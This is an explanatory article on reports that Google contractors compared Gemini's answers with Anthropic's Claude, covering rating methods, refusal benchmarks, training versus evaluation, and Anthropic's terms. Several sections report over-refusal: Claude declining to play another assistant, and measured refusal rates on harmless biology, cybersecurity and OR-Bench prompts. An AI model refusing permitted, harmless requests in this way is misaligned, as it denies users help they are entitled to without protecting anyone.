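# Google's use of Anthropic's Claude outputs to evaluate Gemini

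## What did TechCrunch report about Gemini and Claude?

Gemini is the name of Google's family of large language models and of the chatbot the public uses to access them. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, develops Gemini. Claude is a competing model from Anthropic, an AI company that markets itself as more safety-minded than Google and OpenAI. With both, the user types a request, called a prompt, and the model returns text, called its output.

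On 24 December 2024, the technology news site TechCrunch reported that contractors working on Gemini were rating its answers against Claude's. The story drew attention because Anthropic's commercial terms restrict using Claude to build competing products and Google is a major investor in Anthropic. The account below relies on other outlets' summaries of TechCrunch's article, not the article itself.

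### How side-by-side rating works

An outside firm, not Google, hires the contractors to read and grade what AI models write. One such firm, GlobalLogic, belongs to the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a Guardian article reporting that thousands of GlobalLogic workers rate and moderate Google's AI output.

In a side-by-side rating, the contractor sees a prompt with two answers, here one from Gemini and one from another model. The contractor scores each answer against a list of criteria, then decides which is better. Data Phoenix mentions two criteria, truthfulness and verbosity, meaning whether the answer is correct and whether it is wordier than it needs to be. Suppose the prompt asks how long to boil an egg, and both answers give the right time, but one takes two sentences and the other begins with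 four paragraphs of background. They tie on truthfulness, but the shorter answer scores better on verbosity and is probably rated better overall. Over many prompts, Google learns how often Gemini loses to a rival and on what kinds of requests.

Contractors had up to 30 minutes for each prompt, according to Techzine's *Google uses Anthropic’s Claude to improve Gemini AI*. That is rather little time to check a legal argument. Other rating work for Google seems to have run faster. A GlobalLogic rater whom Casilli quotes from the Guardian described dozens of tasks a day with ten minutes for each.

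### What the contractors saw

TechCrunch based its story on internal correspondence and some of the model outputs. Google's rating platform compared Gemini with other models without naming them, and The AI Report notes that the contractors did not at first know that one of them was Claude. Withholding the name makes sense because a rater who knows which answer comes from the client's own product may score it higher or lower for reasons unrelated to the text.

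Shortly before the article appeared, contractors began to notice references to Claude on the platform. At least one output contained the words "I am Claude, created by Anthropic." This is good but not conclusive evidence that the output came from Claude, since language models sometimes misidentify themselves. The contractors' correspondence also indicated that it did, and Google DeepMind did not dispute this in its reply. Neither Techzine nor Data Phoenix gives the number of prompts, the version of Claude or how long the comparisons had been running.

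A TechCrunch story from the week before bears on how reliable the ratings were. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google had changed its instructions to GlobalLogic. Under the old guidelines, raters were to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" for it. The new ones read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were now to grade the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the field. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a rater with no scientific background could previously have skipped. Raters could now skip a task only if something was missing, such as the prompt or answer, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One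 contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to give the task to someone better qualified.

Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes Google spokesperson Shira McNamara defending the company. McNamara said that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help measure how well Google's systems work.

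The part about style and format seems fair, since people without medical training can tell when an answer rambles, ignores half the question or declines to respond. But the defence does little to support the truthfulness scores. Combining many ratings cancels out the raters' random errors but not the errors they share, such as a tendency to trust a fluent and confident paragraph about a rare disease. At least on technical prompts, a contractor's judgment that Claude was more concise than Gemini therefore deserves more weight than a judgment that it was more accurate.

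Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) ran into a similar problem on a small scale in *OR-Bench*. They asked three workers to label 100 prompts as safe or unsafe. The workers disagreed a good deal, which the paper attributes to differences in background knowledge. A panel of three language models did better than any of the workers.

### What they said about refusals

Much of what the contractors wrote about Claude concerned its refusals. One contractor thought Claude's safety settings were the strictest of all. Data Phoenix adds that Claude refused requests that other assistants did not treat as unsafe, such as to play a different AI assistant. In another case, Claude refused to answer, while Gemini's answer was flagged as a serious safety violation because it involved nudity and bondage.

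Pretending to be another chatbot looks harmless, and refusing to do it denies the user help without protecting anyone in particular. Researchers call this over-refusal. In the nudity case, the refusal looks right, at least by the rules the contractors were applying, because Gemini's answer broke them. However, the wording of the prompt is not public, and an inoffensive answer may have been possible.

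A few chat messages also can't show how often each model refuses, because people usually message colleagues about surprising answers. "Strictest" could describe a gap of one percentage point or of fifty. Measuring the gap would require giving both models the same prompts and counting refusals. The prompts must include harmless ones as well as harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

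Studies disagree on whether models that refuse more harmless requests also refuse more harmful ones. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights, a group that excludes Claude and Gemini, and found practically no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. One of their models, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. A contractor's impression that a model is strict is therefore weak evidence that it is safe unless someone measures both kinds of refusal.

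### Measured refusal rates

Several groups had tested both companies' models before the TechCrunch story. AIR-Bench covers harmful prompts, with 5,694 tests in 314 risk categories based on government regulations and company policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) reproduced the benchmark's refusal rates as of 13 November 2024, six weeks before the article.

OR-Bench was the most demanding test for harmless prompts. Cui and colleagues used one language model to write harmful requests and then rewrite them as harmless ones that still sounded alarming. A typical example is a request for legitimate ways to keep one's assets from being discovered. A panel of three other models removed any prompts that were still unsafe. From the rest, Cui and colleagues kept about 1,000 hard prompts that several leading models had refused, and they added about 600 toxic prompts to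 detect models that answer everything.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded newer scores from HELM Safety, a collection of tests that Stanford University maintains. The two relevant tests are HarmBench and XSTest. Stanford's version of HarmBench puts harmful requests to the model directly, without the tricks that attackers use to get round safeguards, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*. XSTest has 450 prompts and pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe, so it penalises both excessive caution and unsafe compliance. One harmless prompt asks how to "kill" a Docker process, a routine way to stop a computer program. A companion sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) has AIR-Bench scores for the same generation of models.

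| Test | Prompts | Claude | Gemini | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench, November 2024 | Harmful | 3.5 Sonnet: 92.7% refused | 1.5 Pro: 82.2% refused | Future of Life Institute |
| OR-Bench, toxic set, 2024 | Harmful | 3.5 Sonnet: 97.0% refused | 1.5 Pro: 99.4% refused | Cui and colleagues |
| OR-Bench, hard set, 2024 | Harmless | 3.5 Sonnet: 43.8% refused | 1.5 Pro: 88.0% refused | Cui and colleagues |
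| AIR-Bench, November 2025 | Harmful | Sonnet 4.5: 0.90 | 2.5 Pro: 0.74 | Future of Life Institute |
| HarmBench, November 2025 | Harmful | Sonnet 4.5: 0.92 | 2.5 Pro: 0.65 | Future of Life Institute |
| XSTest, November 2025 | Both | Sonnet 4.5: 0.96 | 2.5 Pro: 0.99 | Future of Life Institute |

The 2025 figures are scores out of 1, where higher is better.

The 2024 rows give mixed support to the contractors' impression. Claude was stricter than Gemini on AIR-Bench, but Gemini was stricter on OR-Bench, refusing slightly more of the toxic prompts and twice as many of the harmless ones. The 88% rate is somewhat inflated because the test used prompts that leading models had already refused, which raises any model's rate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also one of the models used to screen the prompts for safety. The contractors may have been rating a different version of Gemini, since Google had previewed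 Gemini 2.0 that month.

Which of the two models refused more also depended on the task. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet the safest of 24 models. It also tested models as graders of other models' harmful answers. On the hardest batch, Claude graded only 72.8% of the answers, mostly because of refusals, while Gemini 1.5 Pro graded 99.8%. But in a study cited in *HELM Safety*, where the models had to label toxic text, Gemini refused 51.9% of the time and Claude 22.5%.

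By late 2025, test results were closer to what the contractors had described. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did clearly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on harmful requests, and Gemini did slightly better on XSTest, which lowers a model's score for needless refusals.

The most recent comparison is Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (August 2026), which tested six models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 7,664 prompts: 5,914 benign, 1,149 controversial and 601 harmful. Jordan counted a response as a refusal only when two judge models from other companies both classified it as one, and separately counted blocks, in which the provider's own filter stops the exchange. The classic tests of over-refusal were close to saturated, so they no longer do much to distinguish current models.

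Jordan also asked both models sixty questions that called for a negative opinion about a type of real institution. When asked directly, Opus 5 complied fully 29.3% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.7%. Jordan chose the questions because Opus 5 sometimes refused them, which makes Gemini's lower rate more striking.

Claude does stand out in a few sensitive fields in 2026. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes twelve harmless biology prompts, run five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate environments in text, all 3,696 provider refusals came from four Claude models, and the stated reason for 99.4% of them was a restriction on cybersecurity content. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of its items and Claude Fable 5 refused 80%. A rater who worked on biology or security prompts would get a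 very different impression of Claude from one who worked on recipes.

### Google DeepMind's reply and the retellings

TechCrunch asked Google whether it had Anthropic's permission to test Gemini against Claude. McNamara, speaking for Google DeepMind, would not say. The statement said that Google sometimes compares the outputs of different models as part of its "evaluation process", and called this "standard industry practice". It added, "However, any suggestion that we have used Anthropic models to train Gemini is inaccurate." Anthropic did not comment on whether it had given permission, and Digital Watch's *Google tests Gemini AI against Anthropic’s Claude* reports that it declined to.

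The statement confirms that Google compared Gemini's outputs with Claude's but denies that it used Claude to train Gemini. Some of the coverage missed this distinction within days. Neowin's headline, *Google won't answer if they got permission to train Gemini on Claude's outputs*, implies that the training had happened. The article describes the side-by-side ratings correctly, but it prints only the first sentence of McNamara's statement, which leaves out Google's denial. *Google is Using Anthropic’s Claude to Fine-Tune Its Gemini AI* (Agarwal, 2024) makes the same mistake in its title, since fine-tuning a model means training it further, though its opening paragraph mentions only contractors comparing answers. iPhone in Canada's *Google Leverages Anthropic’s Claude to Enhance Gemini AI Performance* (2024), published on Christmas Day, included both the confirmation and the denial.

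Some coverage also contained smaller errors. ITdaily's *Google uses Claude from Anthropic to improve Gemini AI* described the contractors as employees and reported that Gemini flagged its own explicit answers as violations, when the contractors had raised the concern. The AI Report wrote that the sentence "I am Claude, created by Anthropic" appeared in many answers, while more careful accounts report at least one.

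The Decoder reported the comparison accurately and described it as common practice in the industry, but it broadened Google's denial. It said Google does not use Anthropic's models to "directly improve" Gemini. McNamara had said only that Google did not train Gemini on them, which is a narrower claim because a company can also improve a model by finding out where a rival does better.

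## Does comparing answers amount to training on them?

Comparing answers does not by itself train anything. After a side-by-side rating, Google has a record of the prompt, Gemini's answer, Claude's answer and the rater's verdict. Whether Claude influences Gemini depends on what Google does with that record. In order from the weakest link between the models to the strongest, Google could measure the gap between them, choose between candidate versions of Gemini, use the verdicts as preference data, or train Gemini to reproduce Claude's answers.

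To see how comparing answers differs from training on them, suppose raters compare the two models on 1,000 prompts and prefer Claude's answer 550 times and Gemini's 450 times.

### Measuring the gap

When used for evaluation, the 1,000 ratings yield one figure, a 45% win rate for Gemini. Developers often convert win rates to Elo points, a rating scale from chess. Here the gap is 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45), or about 35 points. With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way, so Claude's lead is probably real but small.

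Google has published figures of this kind. *Gemma* (2024), its report on a family of smaller models, compares two release candidates with a model from the French company Mistral on about 1,000 prompts. The larger Gemma model won 61.2% of the time and the smaller one 45%.

If Google uses the comparison only to score Gemini, it isn't training Gemini on Claude's answers, because the test leaves Gemini's weights, the internal numerical settings that determine its answers, unchanged.

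### Choosing a version or deciding what to fix

Suppose Google has two candidate versions of Gemini, one that wins 45% of its comparisons with Claude and one that wins 48%, and releases the better one. Claude's answers have affected which of two existing models the public gets, but they played no part in training either one.

*Gemma* describes a related practice. Google tuned hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before a training run, by having a large model automatically rate versions side by side with baseline models.

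Google can also use the ratings to find what to fix in Gemini. Suppose 40 of Gemini's 550 losses came from prompts where Claude refused and Gemini's answer broke the safety rules. Google could write new training examples for such prompts. If Gemini then refused too and raters split those 40 comparisons evenly, its win rate would rise to 47%. Google would be using Claude's answers only to identify Gemini's mistakes, unless the people writing the new examples imitated the Claude answers they had read.

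*Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, mentions a practice that is harder to classify. Besides collecting blind side-by-side ratings, Google built models that imitate human preferences and used them to guide development. If Google trained such a model on ratings of Claude's answers, those answers would influence how Gemini was judged. If Google also used that model to score Gemini's answers during training, it would be a reward model.

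### Preference data for a reward model

When raters compare answers to train a model, the answers normally all come from that model. Anthropic says it trains Claude by having the model generate several answers to a prompt, which human reviewers then evaluate. The method would work the same way if one of the answers came from a rival's model.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, converts the scores into a probability:

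P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Elo uses the same curve on a different scale. A score gap of 0.20 corresponds to 35 Elo points and a 55% chance of winning.

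The reward model starts with poor scores and improves by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly it predicted the rater's choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard loss, which for a single pair is:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The two scores are for the answer the rater preferred and the one the rater rejected, and log is the natural logarithm. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to lower the average loss over all 1,000 pairs. This is the standard method, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and *Gemma* indicates that Google used it for both Gemma and Gemini.

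In one of the 40 safety pairs, the prompt asks for sexually explicit material, Claude refuses, Gemini complies, and the rater prefers the refusal. Suppose the reward model initially scores the refusal 0.2 and Gemini's answer 1.2. Its predicted chance that a rater prefers the refusal is then σ(−1), or 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the refusal's score to, say, 1.5 and lowers the score of Gemini's answer to −0.5. The predicted chance is now 88% and the loss is 0.13.

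Gemini then writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Refusals of explicit requests now score well, so Gemini refuses more of them. Because the reward model gives it only a number, Gemini refuses in its own words, and it acquires a tendency to refuse without being trained directly on Claude's text. But Claude's text helped set the reward model's weights, so it is training data for a tool whose purpose is to train Gemini.

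That tendency can go too far. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach a model to refuse crudely but not to be truthful in subtle cases. Gemini could start refusing harmless requests unless other pairs penalise that. A prompt like the one the contractors mentioned, where Claude would not play a different AI assistant, might produce such a pair. If Gemini took the role and the rater preferred its answer, the pair would push Gemini away from Claude's behaviour.

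In the invented example, 450 of the 1,000 pairs favour Gemini's own answer over Claude's. Preference data therefore pulls Gemini towards the answers raters prefer, which are not always Claude's. Those preferences depend a good deal on the raters' instructions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* similarly notes that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", since the result depends on how the developer collects and combines them.

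Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answer is Claude's, Gemini trains on Claude's wording, which comes close to distillation.

### Training targets, or distillation

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines distillation as training on the outputs of stronger third-party models. The developer sends prompts to the stronger model and trains its own model to give the same answers. In the invented example, Google would discard Gemini's answers and train Gemini to predict Claude's piece by piece. It would not need the verdicts, though it might use them to keep only the 550 answers that won. Gemini would be trained on Claude's text itself, including its facts, structure, tone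 and refusals.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that training a model directly on another model's answers helped only when the other model was stronger. Training on pairs of answers, with one preferred over the other, helped even when the preferred answers came from a model no stronger than the one being trained, because the model could learn from the difference between the two answers. Google could therefore gain from preference data even on tasks where Claude was no better than Gemini.

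### What Google's denial rules out

McNamara's denial that Google had used Anthropic models to train Gemini plainly rules out distillation and, on the most natural reading, preference data as well. A reward model trained on the ratings would exist only to train Gemini, so it would be misleading to base the denial on the distinction between the two. McNamara had also said the week before that ratings do not directly affect Google's algorithms, which supports this reading.

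The denial does not rule out that Google used the comparisons to choose between versions of Gemini or decide what to fix. Both uses fit within the "evaluation process" that McNamara acknowledged, and few people would call either one training on Claude. It would be surprising if Google did neither, since it paid people to spend up to half an hour on a prompt.

The contractors could not check the denial. A rating looks the same to them whether Google plans to use it for evaluation or training, and Google could store it as an evaluation and later turn it into preference data.

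### What Google discloses about its training data

The fullest public account comes from the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose. The *Google Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives Google's answers to the index's questions. Those answers cover the Gemini 2.5 generation, which is newer than the models the contractors rated.

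Google confirmed that it trains on human preference data but would not name the main sources of its human-made data, citing safety and security. It did say that it generates synthetic data with its own models from the Gemini 1.5 and 2.X families, and Stanford CRFM gave it the point for that question.

Google named no outside model, which gives the denial some support. But the question asked only for the five largest sources, and the answer is probably not a full list of the models whose outputs Google uses. It also covered evaluation data, and a year earlier Google had acknowledged comparing model outputs in its evaluations, apparently including Claude's.

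Google said that it collects "a representative sample of model responses" for its reward models, but did not say which models the responses come from. A rival's answers could enter as preference data at this step, and the disclosure does not settle whether they do. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align their models, found earlier Gemini reports similarly short on detail. They state that Google trains reward models on preference data, but not how much data it collected or whether it filtered any out.

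### Why "I am Claude" is weak evidence

The words "I am Claude" are to be expected on a platform that shows Claude's answers beside Gemini's. They could be evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Claude's answers only if Gemini had produced them.

A chatbot's statements about its own training are weak evidence of what it was trained on. Bard, the Google chatbot that preceded Gemini, once generated a claim that its training data included Gmail. The programmer Simon Willison explained that Bard was completing a sentence with statistically likely words, not reporting on itself.

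*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of 27 models (25.93%) misstated their identity. It also lists cases in which Bard and Gemini Pro, when questioned in Chinese, named the Chinese company Baidu as their maker. The paper attributes the confusion to hallucination, the tendency of models to produce fluent falsehoods, because the confused models' outputs differed markedly from those of the models they named. That is a good argument against one model being a renamed copy of another, but a weaker one against a developer having mixed some of a rival's answers into its training data.

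Models still sometimes misidentify themselves. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of 102 models in which over a third named a different model at least once. Asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. The post suggests several causes, including both the many chatbot conversations in web text and distillation. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi", and Anthropic has accused Moonshot and two other companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale.

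A model that always names itself correctly may still have learned from a rival, because developers can train away the mistakes. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), Lee, Zhou and colleagues scored models on how often they falsely identified themselves as another model. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.211, while the version further trained to follow instructions scored zero. The researchers also found little sign of distillation in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is weak evidence in Google's favor. However, their main similarity test compared answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so it reveals little about Claude.

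In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) found large changes between versions of the same model. Under adversarial questioning, Kimi K2.5 directly gave a false identity in 61% of conversations, while its successor, K2.6, did so in 11%. Krishna and Jain call their results correlative and not concrete evidence.

A model's writing style seems to be a better clue to its teacher than the name it gives. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a system to recognise text from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. It identified the right family for all six distilled models whose teachers were known. It also matched 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude, although K2.6 rarely gave a false name in Krishna and Jain's test. Ko and colleagues treat such a match as resemblance, not proof of distillation. They included Gemini as a possible teacher and did not test whether it had learned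 from Claude.

It would be difficult for an outsider to test whether Gemini was trained on Claude's answers. Rawat and colleagues found it very hard to identify a teacher (the model that supplied the training answers) from the student alone, but their method was almost always right when they also had an earlier version of the student. The method compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to each candidate teacher's text. Google has not released Gemini's weights, so outsiders cannot readily calculate those probabilities. The study covers only direct training on a teacher's answers, so a negative result would not rule out training on preference data.

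### The reports about Bard and ChatGPT

Google had faced a similar accusation in 2023 over Bard and OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to 9to5Google, the technology publication The Information reported that Jacob Devlin, a Google AI researcher, had warned senior managers, including chief executive Sundar Pichai, that the Bard team was training on ChatGPT data. Devlin believed the team relied heavily on ShareGPT, a website where people post their ChatGPT conversations. Devlin then left Google, and The Information reported that the company stopped using such data.

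If true, this was distillation, even though Google would have taken the answers from a public website rather than from ChatGPT directly. But the coverage is based on what Devlin believed and on The Information's account. Android Authority's *Google accused of ripping off OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2023) went further and gave the scraping of ShareGPT as the reason for Devlin's resignation.

Google spokesperson Chris Pappas told The Verge, "Bard is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT." BGR reports that when The Verge asked whether Google had ever used ChatGPT data for Bard, Pappas would only refer back to that statement. Because the statement is in the present tense, it would be true even if Google had used the data and then stopped. McNamara's denial about Claude is stronger in this respect because it also covers what Google has done in the past.

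In June 2025, Business Insider reported on documents from Scale AI, a company that supplied Google with human-labelled data. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Scale AI had left them in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. They included at least seven confidential manuals on Bard's weaknesses, such as its difficulty with complex questions, and how contractors should address those weaknesses.

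Windows Central's *To catch up with ChatGPT, Google reportedly cribbed OpenAI's homework* reports that contractors generated thousands of ChatGPT answers, compared them with Bard's and used them to improve Bard's answers. They could earn a 15% bonus for answers that beat ChatGPT's. Scale AI replied that it "did not, and does not, use ChatGPT responses to train Gemini" and that the documents showed standard side-by-side evaluations.

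The bonus suggests that the contractors did more than rate answers. A contractor who reads ChatGPT's answer and then writes a better one for Bard may borrow a fact or a layout without copying a sentence. If Google trained Bard on the improved answers, some of ChatGPT's material would have reached Bard through the contractors, and Scale AI's denial could still be literally true. The coverage does not establish that Google trained Bard on those answers.

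## Did Anthropic's terms allow the comparison?

Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product, but did not mention comparing Claude's answers with another model's. The dispute is over whether evaluating Gemini counts as building it. The terms probably allowed the comparison if Google only measured how well Gemini was doing, but this is much less clear if Google used the results to decide how to change Gemini. Anthropic could have given permission for either use, but Google would not say whether Anthropic had done so.

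### What the clause restricts

Neowin quoted Anthropic's use restriction as it stood in December 2024. Customers could not "access the Services to build a competing product or service", for example "to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic had "expressly approved" it. They also could not reverse engineer or duplicate Claude, or help anyone else do any of these things.

Anthropic's guidance treats training a competing model on Claude's answers as a violation, regardless of why the customer first collected them. The words "access the Services" tie the ban to the customer's purpose in using Claude, so a company that collected answers for a test and decided months later to train on them could argue that it had not accessed Claude to train anything, but that argument is weak.

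Whether Google broke Anthropic's terms also depends on who obtained Claude's answers. The contractors only read what someone else had collected. If an outside firm held the account with Anthropic, that firm was the customer, and the ban on helping a third party would apply to it. Google might then have had no contract with Anthropic to break.

Gemini plainly competes with Claude, so the difficult question is what "build" covers. Training is given as an example, but Anthropic states in both its March 2024 terms for Vertex AI and its current standard terms that the word "including" is not limiting, so there may be other forbidden ways of building a competitor. Courts often interpret an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it, which would have favoured Google. To prevent that, both documents provide that neither party counts as the drafter.

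The wording does not make clear whether the exception for approved uses applies to the whole ban or only to training. In practice this makes little difference, because Anthropic can permit any use in a signed agreement. But Google could not treat the lack of a public objection as permission, because under the terms a delay in enforcing a right does not waive it.

Customers own their outputs under these terms, but owning Claude's answers would not exempt Google from the restriction, which applies to how a customer uses Claude. Anthropic also transfers its rights in the outputs only if the customer complies with the terms.

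Anthropic's current *Commercial Terms of Service* add reselling Claude to the examples of what customers may not do without approval. The rest of the ban on building a competitor is unchanged and still does not mention evaluation.

### Two readings of "build"

On the narrow reading, measuring a product does not count as building it. Google could learn that Gemini loses 55% of its comparisons with Claude, for example, without adding anything to Gemini.

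The broad reading is based on how companies develop AI models. They train a version, test it to find its weaknesses, and train again. If Claude's outputs are the standard for those tests, Claude is part of the process that produces the next Gemini, even if none of its text ends up in the training data.

The readings disagree about only some of the four uses of a rival's answers that Google could have made.

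| Use of Claude's answers | Allowed on the narrow reading? | Allowed on the broad reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the gap | Yes | Yes, if the result does not guide development |
| Choosing a version or deciding what to fix | Probably | No |
| Preference data for a reward model | No | No |
| Distillation | No | No |

Under both readings, the terms prohibit using Claude's outputs as preference data. A reward model trained on that data would not itself compete with Claude, but Google would use it to train Gemini, which does.

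Other companies' terms give the narrow reading some support. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) collects the equivalent clauses of several AI developers. Cohere prohibits people from using one of its models to generate data for commercial purposes that include benchmarking. Microsoft bars customers from using its AI services to improve any other AI service, "directly or indirectly". Either wording would cover most of what Google might have done with the ratings. Anthropic used neither, although a court could find that "build" was broad enough to cover the same uses.

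Google's terms for Gemini similarly bar customers from using the service to "develop models that compete" with it. If comparing answers counts as building or developing, Google's customers would break its terms whenever they tested a competing model against Gemini to decide what to improve. Google would presumably prefer the narrow reading of Anthropic's clause, but it would then have to accept the same reading of its own.

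On balance, Anthropic's terms seem to allow Google to compare Gemini's performance with Claude's, but not to use Claude's answers in training. It is less clear whether Google could use the comparison to choose between versions of Gemini or decide what to fix. Google's denial that it trained Gemini on Claude's answers did not rule out either use.

### Which contract applied

Google could have obtained Claude's answers under at least three kinds of contract, and no public information shows which one applied. Anthropic's standard *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) covered organisations that used its developer console or its API, the interface through which software sends prompts to a model. Anthropic had separate terms for customers who used Claude through Vertex AI, the Google Cloud service that offers Claude on Google's computers. The two companies could also have signed a private agreement,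 which might have allowed comparisons, forbidden them or not mentioned them.

Anthropic's Vertex AI terms are dated 19 March 2024, and their use restriction matches Neowin's quotation word for word (Anthropic, 2024). A newer version may have existed by December, since Anthropic's terms for Amazon's cloud are dated 17 September (Anthropic, 2024).

If Google was the customer under the Vertex AI terms, it would have been both customer and host. Anthropic receives data on how much a customer uses Claude but does not see the prompts or outputs, so it would have known roughly how many requests Google made but not what they were for. A very large number might have raised suspicions. When Anthropic accused Chinese companies of training on Claude in February 2026, it alleged more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Rowe (2026), in *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek,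 MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*.

Anthropic could have asked Google what it was doing. But the customer's duty to answer such requests exists to support the acceptable use policy, a separate document on harmful uses such as inciting violence, so it is less clear that Google would have had to answer questions about building a competitor.

If Anthropic had concluded that Google was breaking the restriction, its quickest remedy would have been suspension. Anthropic suspends a customer on Vertex AI by requiring Google to cut off the customer's access, so it would have had to rely on Google to cut off its own access.

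The same terms bar each party from making public statements about the customer's use of Claude without the other's consent. If those terms applied, both companies had a reason to avoid TechCrunch's question about permission, whatever the answer was. Google's refusal to answer is therefore weak evidence that it had no permission.

### How Anthropic has applied the clause since

Anthropic's best-known use of the clause came in August 2025, when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty, who said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5 and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". If the staff used Claude to write code for GPT-5, they were building a competing product on either reading of the clause. OpenAI said it had used Claude to benchmark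 its progress, and called this standard in the industry.

OpenAI's reported comparisons resemble what Google's contractors described. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models. The tests covered coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm and defamation. An extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* adds that the results helped OpenAI "make adjustments as needed", so OpenAI reportedly used the tests to decide what to fix as well as to measure the gap.

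But Nulty's public complaint was about the coding tools, not these comparisons. Nulty also said Anthropic would continue to give OpenAI access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", which Nulty called standard industry practice. Google's spokesperson had defended the Gemini comparisons in almost the same words eight months earlier. The Decoder noted that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify for this access.

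Nulty's statement could mean that Anthropic does not consider benchmarking to be building a competing product, so Google needed no permission. It could also mean that Anthropic does consider it so but chooses to approve it, and then Google needed permission and may or may not have had it. Nulty's description of benchmarking as standard practice fits the first interpretation better, since companies do not usually describe a breach of their terms that way. But Nulty did not define benchmarking or say whether a developer may change its model in response to the results.

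Commercial rivalry could also have motivated the cut-off, which makes it a poor guide to what the clause means. Two months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn most of its Claude access from Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Anthropic's standard terms let it end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, so it can drop a competitor without showing that the competitor broke a rule.

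Anthropic explains the restriction in a support article, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*. Customers may train tools that do not compete with Claude, such as systems that sort documents or detect the sentiment of a review. They may not train general-purpose chatbots or use Claude's outputs "as training targets". This rules out distillation. A reward model for Gemini would resemble the permitted sorting tools, but it is probably ruled out too because it would be used to train a general-purpose chatbot.

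The article is about training and does not mention evaluation. Its examples of prohibited uses concern training or copying a model. It also states that customers need written permission to "train or develop AI models" with Claude. "Develop" could include testing, but that word alone is weak evidence of a ban on benchmarking.

### A comparison that both companies agreed to

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models by agreement. OpenAI (2025) published its results on 27 August, less than four weeks after the cut-off. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models and relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API and reported their scores beside those of four of its own models.

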